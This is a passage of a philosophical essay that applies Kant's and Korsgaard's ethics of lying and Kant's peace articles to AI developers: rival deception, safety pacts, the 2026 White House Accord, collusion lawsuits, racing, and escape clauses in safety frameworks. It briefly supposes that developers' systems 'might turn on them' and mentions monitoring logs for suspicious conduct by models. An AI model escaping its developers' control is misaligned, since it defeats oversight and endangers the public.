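The lie is harder to justify under Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to require that the other person *could* assent to what one is doing, whether or not she would. Suppose a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan, and the lender sees through him but hands over the money anyway. She is making him a gift or pretending to believe him, because nobody can accept a promise they know is false. Nor can anyone assent to other actions that work only because they are ignorant or powerless, so on this reading the formula rules out every lie, including the lie to the murderer.

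Kant thought his formulas were equivalent. Korsgaard concludes that the formula of humanity is stricter, because whatever fails the test of universal law also fails the test of humanity, but not the other way round. She gives the two formulas different jobs, following the political philosopher John Rawls, who first worked out what a just society would be like if everyone complied with its rules and then asked what to do when people do not.

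Korsgaard holds that people should live by the formula of humanity in ordinary life. When living by it would make them tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work toward and a guide to the least objectionable response. The formula of universal law always applies, so however bad the circumstances, nobody may do what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

Korsgaard's permission to lie to a deceiver depends on his method, not on how bad his aims are, and this has an awkward result when his aims are good. A philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. Korsgaard admits she cannot show that it would be impermissible for someone who sees through him to lie and collect the money, though she sees no good reason to do so. By contrast, a person has two reasons to lie to the murderer, the duty to help others and the self-respect that makes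 her refuse to let her honesty serve a murder. Korsgaard says the best response to the philanthropist is to tell him that one knows what he is up to, and that this would also be the best response to the murderer if it worked.

Korsgaard finds a precedent for her two levels in Kant's writings on war. Kant thought the highest political good was possible only in a condition of peace, but he did not tell nations to act as if they already had peace, which would make them easy victims. He drew up laws of war that keep peace as a long-range goal. Korsgaard proposes that individuals similarly need special principles for dealing with evil.

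### Deceiving deceivers and the ban on false news

Those same laws of war forbid a state to employ agents to spread false news, even in self-defence. This seems to be a problem for a theory that is modelled on them but permits lying.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Korsgaard's argument works only while the deceiver thinks he is fooling the other person. She says that if the murderer announces his intentions, one should refuse to answer, and may lie only if he forces an answer. Enemies who have already betrayed each other are in much the same position as that murderer, since the besiegers who mistreated the garrison know that the other side knows what they did. If every betrayed army offered false terms in return, no betrayer would believe the terms it was offered.

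| Person to whom one lies | Does he think he is fooling the speaker? | Universal law | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender, about repaying a loan | No, he is honest | Fails | Fails |
| A murderer who hides his purpose | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| A murderer who has announced it | No | Fails | Fails |
| The disguised philanthropist | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| An enemy who has openly broken surrender terms | No | Fails | Fails |

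The last row is an inference, since Korsgaard does not discuss false surrenders. If the inference is right, her permission covers resisting an ongoing deception but not retaliating for one that has been discovered.

Her permission would not cover most false news either. A developer that answers a rival's faked test results by faking its own also deceives customers, regulators and honest competitors, who have not put themselves in an unprotected position.

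A rival's deception might release the other side to lie, but only to the deceiver. Suppose a rival's employee poses as a customer to find out when a new model will be ready, and the salesperson recognises him and gives him the wrong month. Kant might not object. Shell cites his lectures on ethics, in which a highwayman demands to know where his victim keeps his purse. Kant does not count a false answer as true deception, because the robber does not expect an honest one. The fake customer differs from the robber in that he does expect the truth, though only because he thinks his own deception has worked.

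Kant and Korsgaard still conflict over a state that sends false news only to a government that is deceiving it. Kant makes no exception for this case, and Korsgaard's argument seems to require one. She could probably give up the exception without much loss, since she wants principles like Kant's laws of war, which include the ban on false news. She would also have a practical reason to give it up, because people who follow the rule "lie to deceivers" will sometimes lie to those they have mistaken for deceivers.

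The invented pact on safety tests, which was worth signing only above 75% confidence, shows what such mistakes could cost. Keep its other numbers, but suppose that honest parties also lie whenever they suspect their partner, and that they wrongly suspect an honest partner with probability *s*. Confidence in the next declaration becomes

0.90 × 0.98 × (1 − *s*) + 0.10 × 0.50,

which drops below 75% when *s* exceeds about 21%. Two honest developers who wrongly suspected each other just over a fifth of the time would have no use for the pact, although neither had ever set out to cheat an honest partner.

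### Reprisals, suspended treaties and emergencies

International lawyers have traditionally been more lenient than Kant toward a party whose enemy breaks the rules. They have allowed belligerent reprisals, which are acts that would normally violate the laws of war but that a state commits to make its enemy stop violating them. By custom, the state must try other remedies first, give a warning, keep the reprisal proportionate and stop once the enemy complies. Like Kant, these lawyers start from a state of nature, where no court enforces the rules. They reason that the parties must therefore enforce the rules themselves, and that a violator has little to fear from an enemy who will never break them.

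Kant objects in section 56 to states that retaliate without first seeking redress peacefully, and he compares this to starting a war without declaring it. Orend infers that Kant wanted states to seriously attempt a peaceful solution before using any force. Retaliation after such an attempt might then be legitimate, but presumably only by permissible means.

Poison gas is a difficult case for this view. Many states that ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas in war, reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, and historians commonly attribute this partly to fear of retaliation. Kant forbade the use of poisoners, but a similar ban held here partly because each side was ready to break it if the other did. A state that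 publicly followed Kant would have had to promise never to retaliate in kind, which might have encouraged its enemy to use gas first.

Reprisals do not always work so well. In October 1942 Germany shackled Allied prisoners captured at Dieppe, saying that Allied troops had tied up German captives. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return, Germany shackled more, and in December Britain and Canada gave up. Treaties have gradually restricted reprisals, first against prisoners of war, then against the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, and in 1977 against civilians generally. Britain reserved some freedom to retaliate when it ratified the 1977 rule.

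Even someone who accepts the threat to use gas should doubt that treachery can serve as a reprisal. A reprisal changes the enemy's conduct only if the enemy recognises it as one, which would make a lie fail. A state that announces it will lie until its enemy stops lying will deceive nobody. If the state lies first and explains afterwards, the enemy has reason to doubt everything it says, including its promise to stop lying.

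Suspending a treaty is easier to reconcile with Kant. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach. The rules for treaties with more parties are more complicated, but any innocent party may suspend its performance if one breach radically changes every party's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty. A pact among AI developers could easily be of this kind, since a company that secretly drops its safeguards may change the competitive position of all the others.

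Article 60 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. The UN's International Law Commission made similar exceptions in its articles on state responsibility (2001). A wronged state may withhold some of what it owes the wrongdoer, but it must still respect the wrongdoer's diplomats and follow any agreed procedure for settling disputes. This is quite close to Kant's position, since a breach can excuse the victim from performing its side of a bargain but not from protecting people or keeping open the channels that might end the quarrel.

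Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, defends a much larger exception. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a community may override even civilian immunity in a "supreme emergency", when defeat is close and the enemy's victory would be an exceptional catastrophe. His main example is Britain facing Nazi Germany alone, when bombing German cities seemed to be its only means of attack. He thinks the bombing continued well after this justification had ceased to apply.

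A developer might say the same about a reckless rival that was about to build superintelligence. But each competitor could sincerely believe this of the others, and the danger could seem imminent for years. Korsgaard objects more generally to breaking rules whenever keeping them would have "very bad" consequences. People have to decide for themselves how bad that is, and if very bad consequences justify a breach, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones do not.

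Kant discusses necessity through the case of a shipwrecked man who saves his own life by pushing another off a plank. He thinks the man acts wrongly and has no right to do this, but that the law cannot punish him because no threatened penalty could outweigh the fear of certain drowning. Walzer similarly thinks that leaders who override the rules in an emergency still bear guilt for it. A developer that lied in a true emergency might likewise deserve leniency, but a company that faced nothing worse than losing a market would not have this excuse.

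### What the honest side can still do

Kant does not let a cheated party lie in return, but he leaves it several ways to retaliate by openly withholding cooperation. If dishonest developers gain by lying and honest ones never retaliate, the honest ones will fall behind, and eventually the cheats will run the industry. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, held around 1980, also seem to support retaliation. The winning program, Tit for Tat, began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move. It retaliated by openly withholding cooperation, without lying about its moves.

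The developer whose competitor has secretly dropped a promised safety test can publish what it knows. Kant says that the violation of a public treaty concerns all nations because it threatens the freedom of them all. Exposure can also seriously harm the competitor, since every potential partner may trust it less, not only the one it deceived. The developer needs evidence, though, because an accusation based on a hunch could itself be false news.

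The developer can also withdraw from the agreement, provided that it says so. Members of Kant's own league of states could dissolve it at any time. But the developer may not stop testing while letting everyone believe that it continues. Leaving the agreement also does not settle whether the developer should stop testing, because the test protects people who broke no promise as well.

The wronged developer may also compete harder by honest means, subject to the worry about speed, or form an alliance. Kant allows states to ally for defence, but not for aggression or expansion, and he calls on them to unite against a treaty-breaker and take away its power to repeat the wrong. They may not divide up its territory, because its people keep their right to form a state. AI developers might jointly refuse to share safety research with a cheat until it accepted outside checks, if competition law allowed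 it. Conspiring to ruin the company and share out its customers would be closer to what Kant forbids.

All of these responses depend on learning of the breach in time, because exposure and alliances do little once the race is over. Korsgaard finds it grotesque to tell the murderer at the door the truth and then say that one has done one's part. A developer that had lost to a cheat might feel the same about its own honesty, though Kant would accept the loss.

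The forbidden means might have added little, though. A developer that does not know of the breach has nothing to retaliate against, and one that can prove the breach can expose it. Lying or bribery would matter mainly to a developer that knows of the breach but can neither prove it nor catch up honestly. Such cases are possible, but in them outsiders have the least reason to believe that there was a breach.

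## How far companies resemble states at war

A cheated developer can go to court, a remedy Kant's states lacked. If a rival in the same country steals its model weights, bribes its engineers or lies to it in a contract, the developer can sue, and prosecutors may bring charges. Between two companies in California, Kant's articles therefore partly repeat the law, and retaliation in kind is harder to excuse than it was for states that had no court.

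Courts help less when the rivals are in different countries. An American developer can win a judgment at home against a Chinese laboratory and still have no way to enforce it in China. International law does little to fill the gap. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, names the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were among its early signatories, but China does not belong to the Council, and the convention binds states rather than companies.

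Even a working court needs a law to apply. A judge can decide whether a company stole a file, but cannot as easily decide whether it tested a model long enough before release. California and the European Union have begun to legislate on frontier safety, but the United States still has no federal statute that sets a standard. Companies therefore least resemble states in Kant's state of nature when the issue is theft within one country, and most resemble them when the issue is safety rules across borders.

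### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control over the most capable ("frontier") models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor assesses it independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

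The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Before its release, House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that enforcement remained an open question.

The first deadlines were set on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim to" have them meet by the January date.

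Kant would not have called this a lawful condition. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he holds that every right in the strict sense carries an authority to compel. He puts claims that nobody can enforce in a separate category, equity. His example is a business partner whose contract promised equal shares, but who did more than the others and lost more as a result. Fairness entitles him to more, but a judge cannot work out how much from the contract. A signatory that spent heavily on its controls while another did the minimum would have a similar complaint, but there would be no judge to hear it.

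The Accord still changes what counts as defection. From January, a signatory without an outside auditor will be breaking an agreement with its rivals. The companies had no such agreement before September. The auditors might also provide some verification, although each company picks its own. The Accord does not apply to the Chinese developers, who did not sign it.

### Government control over releases

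The American government has meanwhile gained real power over its developers by another route. In an order of 2 June, Trump asked them to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

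The government then got much of the effect of a permit system without creating one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The whole public lost access to Fable until 1 July, though the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using it. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for official agreement before releasing it broadly.

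In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the scheme is voluntary in name only. A White House official denied approving releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government reportedly settled its framework for such models in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

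American developers therefore have a superior, which Kant's states did not, but they lack common *public* rules. Kant defines public right as the laws that have to be made public, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished framework holds every developer to the same standard. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Such power may even increase distrust between rivals, since each has a reason to seek favor with the officials who decide.

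None of this would excuse a developer who behaved as though no authority were possible. Kant says people who cannot avoid wronging one another must enter a society where everyone's belongings are secure. For developers, this suggests a duty to support published, enforceable rules. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### From war to competition

If a rule binds even enemies at war, it may seem obvious that it also binds competitors. Enemies have a better excuse for breaking it, because they may be fighting for their lives. A company that loses customers to a better product has not even been wronged, since customers are free to leave. For Kant, right concerns how one person's actions affect another's freedom, not what the other merely wishes for.

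The inference is not valid as it stands, though, because a rule for war applies to a milder contest only if the reason for the rule applies there too. For example, even in war, soldiers must distinguish themselves from civilians, usually by wearing a uniform. This rule exists to protect civilians from attack, which is not a problem in offices, so it does not follow that software engineers must wear uniforms to work.

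Article 6 exists because enemies must be able to end their war by agreement. Two soap manufacturers never have to end their competition, and the public is better off if they don't. AI developers are different insofar as they need to cooperate on safety, for example by warning each other about a dangerous flaw or relying on each other's test results. A lie in one of those exchanges does the kind of damage to trust that Kant feared, while a misleading code name for a new model does not. Kant's reasoning therefore applies to only part of what competitors do to each other.

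Kant's permissions do not carry over to companies in the same way as his prohibitions. He set no limit of degree on how states could fight an unjust enemy, but he was writing about states that had to defend themselves. A company whose rival has broken a pact has typically lost some of its lead or revenue, and it cannot claim a state's right of self-defence for such a loss.

A developer might reply that this competition is not mild, because whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. If so, the contest is like a war, and the ban on treachery applies directly, without an inference from a harder case to an easier one. But the developer would then also regain the permission to compete without limit, at least as far as the rival is concerned.

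### People outside the contest

Most of the people an AI disaster would harm do not work for any developer and have promised nothing to one. Kant adopts the Roman law command to wrong no one, and adds that it holds even if obeying it means giving up all dealings with other people. On this view, a developer cannot excuse wronging people by saying that competition makes the command impractical.

In his remarks on necessity, Kant distinguishes an unjust attacker, whom I may forestall by force, from a person who has done me no harm, such as a shipwrecked man whose plank I need to save myself. Danger gives me no right to use violence against the second. A treacherous rival may be something like the attacker, but the public is in the position of the man on the plank. A rival's breach may therefore release a developer from obligations to that rival, but not from obligations to anyone else.

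Developers sometimes say that holding back is pointless when a rival will go ahead anyway. Suppose that any developer who skips a certain safety test adds an independent 2% chance of a disaster. If one developer skips it, the risk is 2%. If both do, the risk is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%.

When the second developer also skips the test, the risk of disaster rises by 1.96 percentage points, almost as much as if the rival had run it. In general, the increase is the developer's own risk multiplied by the chance that the rival causes no disaster. The rival's breach therefore makes little difference to this increase unless the rival is very likely to cause a disaster, or the two models would cause the same one, say by giving the same attackers the same weapon.

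Rivals' actions can still affect what the duty requires. If a rival has released a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, the public may be safer if other developers quickly give a comparable model to the people who defend networks. The duty to protect the public hasn't changed, but it now requires speed. A developer that hurries for this reason has to show that the public benefits, not just that a rival went first.

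Kant is less helpful about how much risk is too much. He writes about acts that violate somebody's freedom, but a reckless release may well harm nobody. Every carter in Königsberg imposed some risk on pedestrians, and Kant surely did not think that every carter wronged everyone he passed. The rule "Do wrong to no one" does not by itself establish that imposing a 2% chance of disaster is wrong and imposing a one-in-a-billion chance is not. Courts and legislatures settle such questions for traffic and medicine, but they have hardly begun to for frontier AI.

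### Buying a rival

Article 2, which forbids acquiring states, applies poorly to companies. Kant bases it on the claim that a state is a moral person and not property, whereas a company has owners who are entitled to sell it. When SpaceX absorbed xAI, no nation lost the power to govern itself, and employees who disliked the new owner could resign. If such a purchase is wrong, it is probably because it leaves customers or the public worse off, which is a matter for competition law.

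Survival is a weaker excuse for a company that breaks its word than for a state. A state that loses a war may lose its independence and its citizens' freedom. When a developer goes bankrupt, its investors lose money and its engineers find other jobs, often with a competitor, so a company can rarely claim that it broke its word to save a people.

Because a company can be bought, its promises are less durable than a state's. Treaties normally survive a change of government, but someone who buys a developer's models and computers may not take over its safety framework (its published policy on safeguards). The buyer can then abandon the safeguards without breaking any promise of its own. Kant's states would avoid this problem as long as they obeyed article 2, which forbids one state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A developer that relies on a rival's commitment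 would want to know whether that commitment binds a future owner.

### Trust and collusion

Trust between competitors can be bad for everyone else. A price-fixing cartel is a kind of peace among sellers, and it lasts only while each member trusts the others to keep their word. American prosecutors deliberately undermine that trust by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. Kant assumed that peace between states would be good for people generally, but the same assumption about companies is often false.

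Four subscribers to AI services have made this objection in court. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they point to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development and leaders of the other three companies voiced agreement. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal deal that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

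Earlier cases give some support to each side. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition would make buildings less safe, so a good motive may not save an agreement. But the plaintiffs also have to show that an agreement existed, and in 2007 the Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support such a claim.

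Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that the work did not have to wait for an exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the strict prohibitions, because following them doesn't require an agreement with a rival. A developer can refrain from faking its test results or bribing a rival's engineers without ever contacting the rival. Honesty requires its statements to be true, but a developer doesn't have to tell competitors its prices or release dates, and sharing those could itself look like collusion.

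Restraint is legally risky when it depends on other companies. "We will slow down if you do" is an offer, and a rival that accepts it has made an agreement. When Kant's distinction is applied to companies, the duties that bind a developer whatever its rivals do are therefore also the ones it can fulfil with the least legal risk. A developer that waits for others before acting may need a government's help to coordinate with them.

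Kant's reasoning protects only the confidence that parties need to come under common laws. A shared channel for warnings about dangerous flaws depends on this confidence. A secret promise to divide up customers evades common laws that already exist, so a company that reports the cartel to prosecutors commits no perfidy. The safety meetings planned under the Accord are probably closer to the warning channel, but a voluntary accord could hardly protect them from a private lawsuit.

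### Whether there is a race

AI developers usually defend their speed by saying that they are in a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that racing behaviour does not prove that racing benefits the racers. Chess champions could play each other fiercely at an event that gave prizes only for checkers. AI developers are hurrying, but this may not serve even their own interests, because the systems they build might turn on them. Grace compares them to rival cities, each straining to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one.

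Her doubt adds a third possibility to the two that writers on AI races usually discuss. Capri describes the United States and China as in a prisoner's dilemma over military AI, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma. The table shows what would be best for a purely selfish party in each case.

| Situation | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race |
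| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race |
| Racing does not pay | Hold back | Hold back |

Which row is right depends on how dangerous speed is. Suppose a rival is racing, and a developer would raise its own chance of winning from 20% to 50% by racing too. If the prize is worth 100, the extra chance is worth 30. Suppose speed also adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the developer loses control of its own system. Racing is then worthwhile only if the developer counts that disaster as a loss of less than 300, or three times the prize. People who might die in the disaster would presumably put the loss much higher. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a race may look worthwhile in a company's accounts even when the risks outweigh the benefits for the people who work there.

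Grace claims only that speed is not *clearly* in a developer's interest. A company that falls behind can lose customers, investors and staff within months, and those losses are easier to predict than a catastrophe. But the doubt still matters, because people use the supposed race to justify imposing large burdens on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments work only if the incentives really favour racing. A rival's speed doesn't show that they do, because the rival may be making a mistake.

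## Safety promises with hidden or open escape clauses

A developer that doubts the value of racing could promise to hold back, but the promise's worth depends partly on how the developer can get out of it. Kant's first article deals with a hidden way out. The escape clauses in safety frameworks are mostly public, which is more honest but not necessarily much safer.

### The reservation behind a peace treaty

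In Article 1, Kant imagines states that make peace only because they are too exhausted to keep fighting, while one of them plans to revive an old claim once it has recovered. He calls their agreement a mere truce, because he holds that a genuine treaty wipes out every existing ground for a future war, even grounds that neither side knows about and that somebody might later find in old documents.

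Kant calls the silent reservation Jesuit casuistry. Some Jesuit moralists had taught that an unspoken condition could limit what a speaker was bound to do, as if a debtor could say "I will pay you on Friday", silently add "if I feel like it", and owe nothing. Kant replies only that making such a reservation is beneath a ruler's dignity and acting on it is beneath a minister's. He expects people who measure a state's glory by its growing power to find him pedantic.

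Taken literally, article 1 would let a ruler escape a treaty by later revealing that he had made a secret reservation, since the reservation would make the treaty invalid. Kant cannot have wanted that, and his translator Jonathan Bennett thinks he meant to rule out this excuse. On Bennett's reading, the ruler owes everything he appeared to promise.

Kant objects to a peace treaty that secretly reserves grounds for a future war because it is dishonest and because it isn't peace. The second objection can apply without the first. If two states openly agree that either may resume the war after five years, neither deceives the other, but they have only a truce. A safety promise with a published escape clause may likewise be honest without being a lasting commitment.

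### The publicity test

Kant's test for hidden policies comes in the second appendix to the essay. He argues that justice must be something everyone can know about, so a claim of right has to survive being made public. The test goes like this:

1. State the maxim, which is the policy together with its purpose.
2. Check that acting on it would affect other people's rights.
3. Imagine announcing it openly.
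4. Ask whether the announcement would defeat the purpose, either because the policy needs secrecy or because it would inevitably turn everybody against it.
5. If it would, the policy is unjust. If it would not, the test gives no verdict.

Kant insists that being able to announce a policy does not prove that it is just, since a person with enough power has no need to hide his plans. In his example from domestic law, a people cannot announce in advance that it will sometimes rebel, but a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute the ringleaders.

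Kant gives the example of a broken promise in which one state has promised another aid, a province or a subsidy, and later its own welfare comes to depend on getting out of the promise. Its ruler reasons that he has two roles. As sovereign, he answers to nobody in the state, but he is also its highest official and answers to it for its welfare. He made the promise as sovereign and uses his role as an official to release himself.

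Kant argues that if a ruler announced this policy, other states would avoid him or ally against him, and his promises would no longer get him anything. The policy works only while it is secret, so it is wrong. Kant adds that such cases presuppose some law-governed association between states, if only a voluntary league. AI developers have at most a partial equivalent.

In the appendix, Kant also extends the idea of a mental reservation to public contracts worded so that one party can later interpret them to its own advantage. A public clause can therefore still hide something if its author alone decides what it means.

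### Four ways out of a promise

A developer that promises to test every new model for a month before release could escape the promise in at least four ways.

| Way out | What happens | Article 1 | Publicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reservation | It never meant to test a model that was urgently needed, and hid this | Condemned | Fails |
| Published condition | It said from the start that it would stop testing if a rival did | Not condemned, unless loose wording hides the real terms | Usually passes |
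| Open withdrawal | It meant the promise, changed its mind and announced this | Not condemned | Fails if the policy all along was to leave whenever the promise became costly |
| Quiet lapse | It meant the promise, but later stopped testing and told nobody | Not condemned as worded | Fails |

In article 1, Kant directly condemns only the secret reservation, because the article concerns what a party has in mind when it signs. Quietly letting a promise lapse is still wrong, since others go on relying on tests that no longer happen. A lapse can also turn into a secret reservation, because a developer that has stopped testing but repeats the promise at each product launch makes a new false promise every time.

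When a developer announces that it is abandoning a safety promise, outsiders cannot see whether it had secretly reserved the right to leave or had promised honestly and later changed its mind. They have to judge by other evidence, such as what the developer first said about its freedom to leave, whether it ever gave up anything significant to keep its word, and whether it left just as the promise was about to restrict its conduct.

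### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

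That commitment already had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote under which it might lower its safeguards if an ordinary competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

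Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July and the newest version available in November, gives the reasons. Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

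The company now distinguishes between plans it expects to carry out whatever others do and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says that its earlier policy applied whether or not other developers did the same. Given the footnote, this slightly overstates how strict that policy was.

Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because the situation looked likely enough to prepare for. Kant distrusted this kind of reasoning. In the passage where he condemns self-serving contracts, he also condemns states that treat a neighbour's probable rise to dominance as a legal ground for destroying it. Loosening one's own promise is far milder than attacking a neighbour, but in both cases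 a party acts on a forecast of what its rival will do.

A board can amend a policy in days, so Anthropic could have kept the commitment until a rival forced a decision. But people would then have relied on it for longer, and the company would have dropped it just when they needed it. If Anthropic had already concluded that it would not pause alone, leaving the old text in place would have turned an honest promise into something close to a promise with a mental reservation.

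### What Anthropic still promises about competitors

Three commitments in Appendix A of the policy depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have such a model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
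| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor improves | "Strong evidence" that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match or beat it, but "not necessarily" to delay |

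Suppose a careless rival is close behind Anthropic. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have the required lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. This is the case that worries people most about a race. The gap is deliberate, since Anthropic revised the policy to avoid pausing alone in such a case.

Delaying also tends to end the promise to delay while in the lead, because rivals catch up. A developer three months ahead can wait about three months before the promise lapses. That could still help it finish a safety test, but it would not be enough for a research problem that takes years.

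Anthropic would also judge for itself what counts as clear evidence or a significant lead, which could allow the self-serving interpretation that Kant warned about. The company acknowledges the difficulty, calling the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and saying it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a rival cannot rely on this because it permits a pause without committing Anthropic to one.

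### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the earlier rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two otherwise would. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

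In early November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended its prospectus to say that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, in which Anthropic determined this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The company was still evaluating the implications.

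This may not activate the promises in Appendix A. They concern particular models, and a day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The company could therefore be past the threshold without having a model that is. Even if it will soon have one, it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will, since an OpenAI model tied with Anthropic's for first place on a leading index in late October. Judging by its wording, Appendix A probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay in November.

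Anthropic's unconditional plans for this threshold would still apply after a competitor's breach. The company says it will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and externally reviewed reports on the results.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The securities filing that disclosed it is public, but few people look there for a change in a safety policy. Outsiders also cannot check the timing. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic made its own judgment later and has withheld some of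 the forecasts behind it. When only the party that made a promise can tell whether a published condition holds, others are not much better off than if the condition were secret.

Anthropic may yet promise to slow down alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), its October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development, but it is not yet known whether the framework will contain such a promise.

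### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has created or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

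Google DeepMind attached a broader condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It did not say how many organisations would have to do so, or how similar their protocols would have to be. Both companies revise their frameworks, so these 2025 clauses may have changed, and a rival that relies on one has to keep checking it.

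OpenAI and Anthropic place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's second scenario requires the company to match its competitors only once it has strong evidence that they are all careful. Because competing laboratories keep much of their work private, this difference may matter more than anything else in the wording.

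Suppose a developer has five relevant rivals. For each, independently, there is an 80% chance that the evidence shows the rival to be careful, a 5% chance that it shows the rival to be careless, and a 15% chance that it settles nothing. A promise that holds only if all five prove careful is in force with a probability of

0.80⁵ ≈ 33%.

A promise that holds unless at least one proves careless is in force with a probability of

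0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Rivals behave the same way in both calculations, which differ only in how they treat doubt. A developer that wanted a condition about rivals without giving up most of the promise would choose the second form.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

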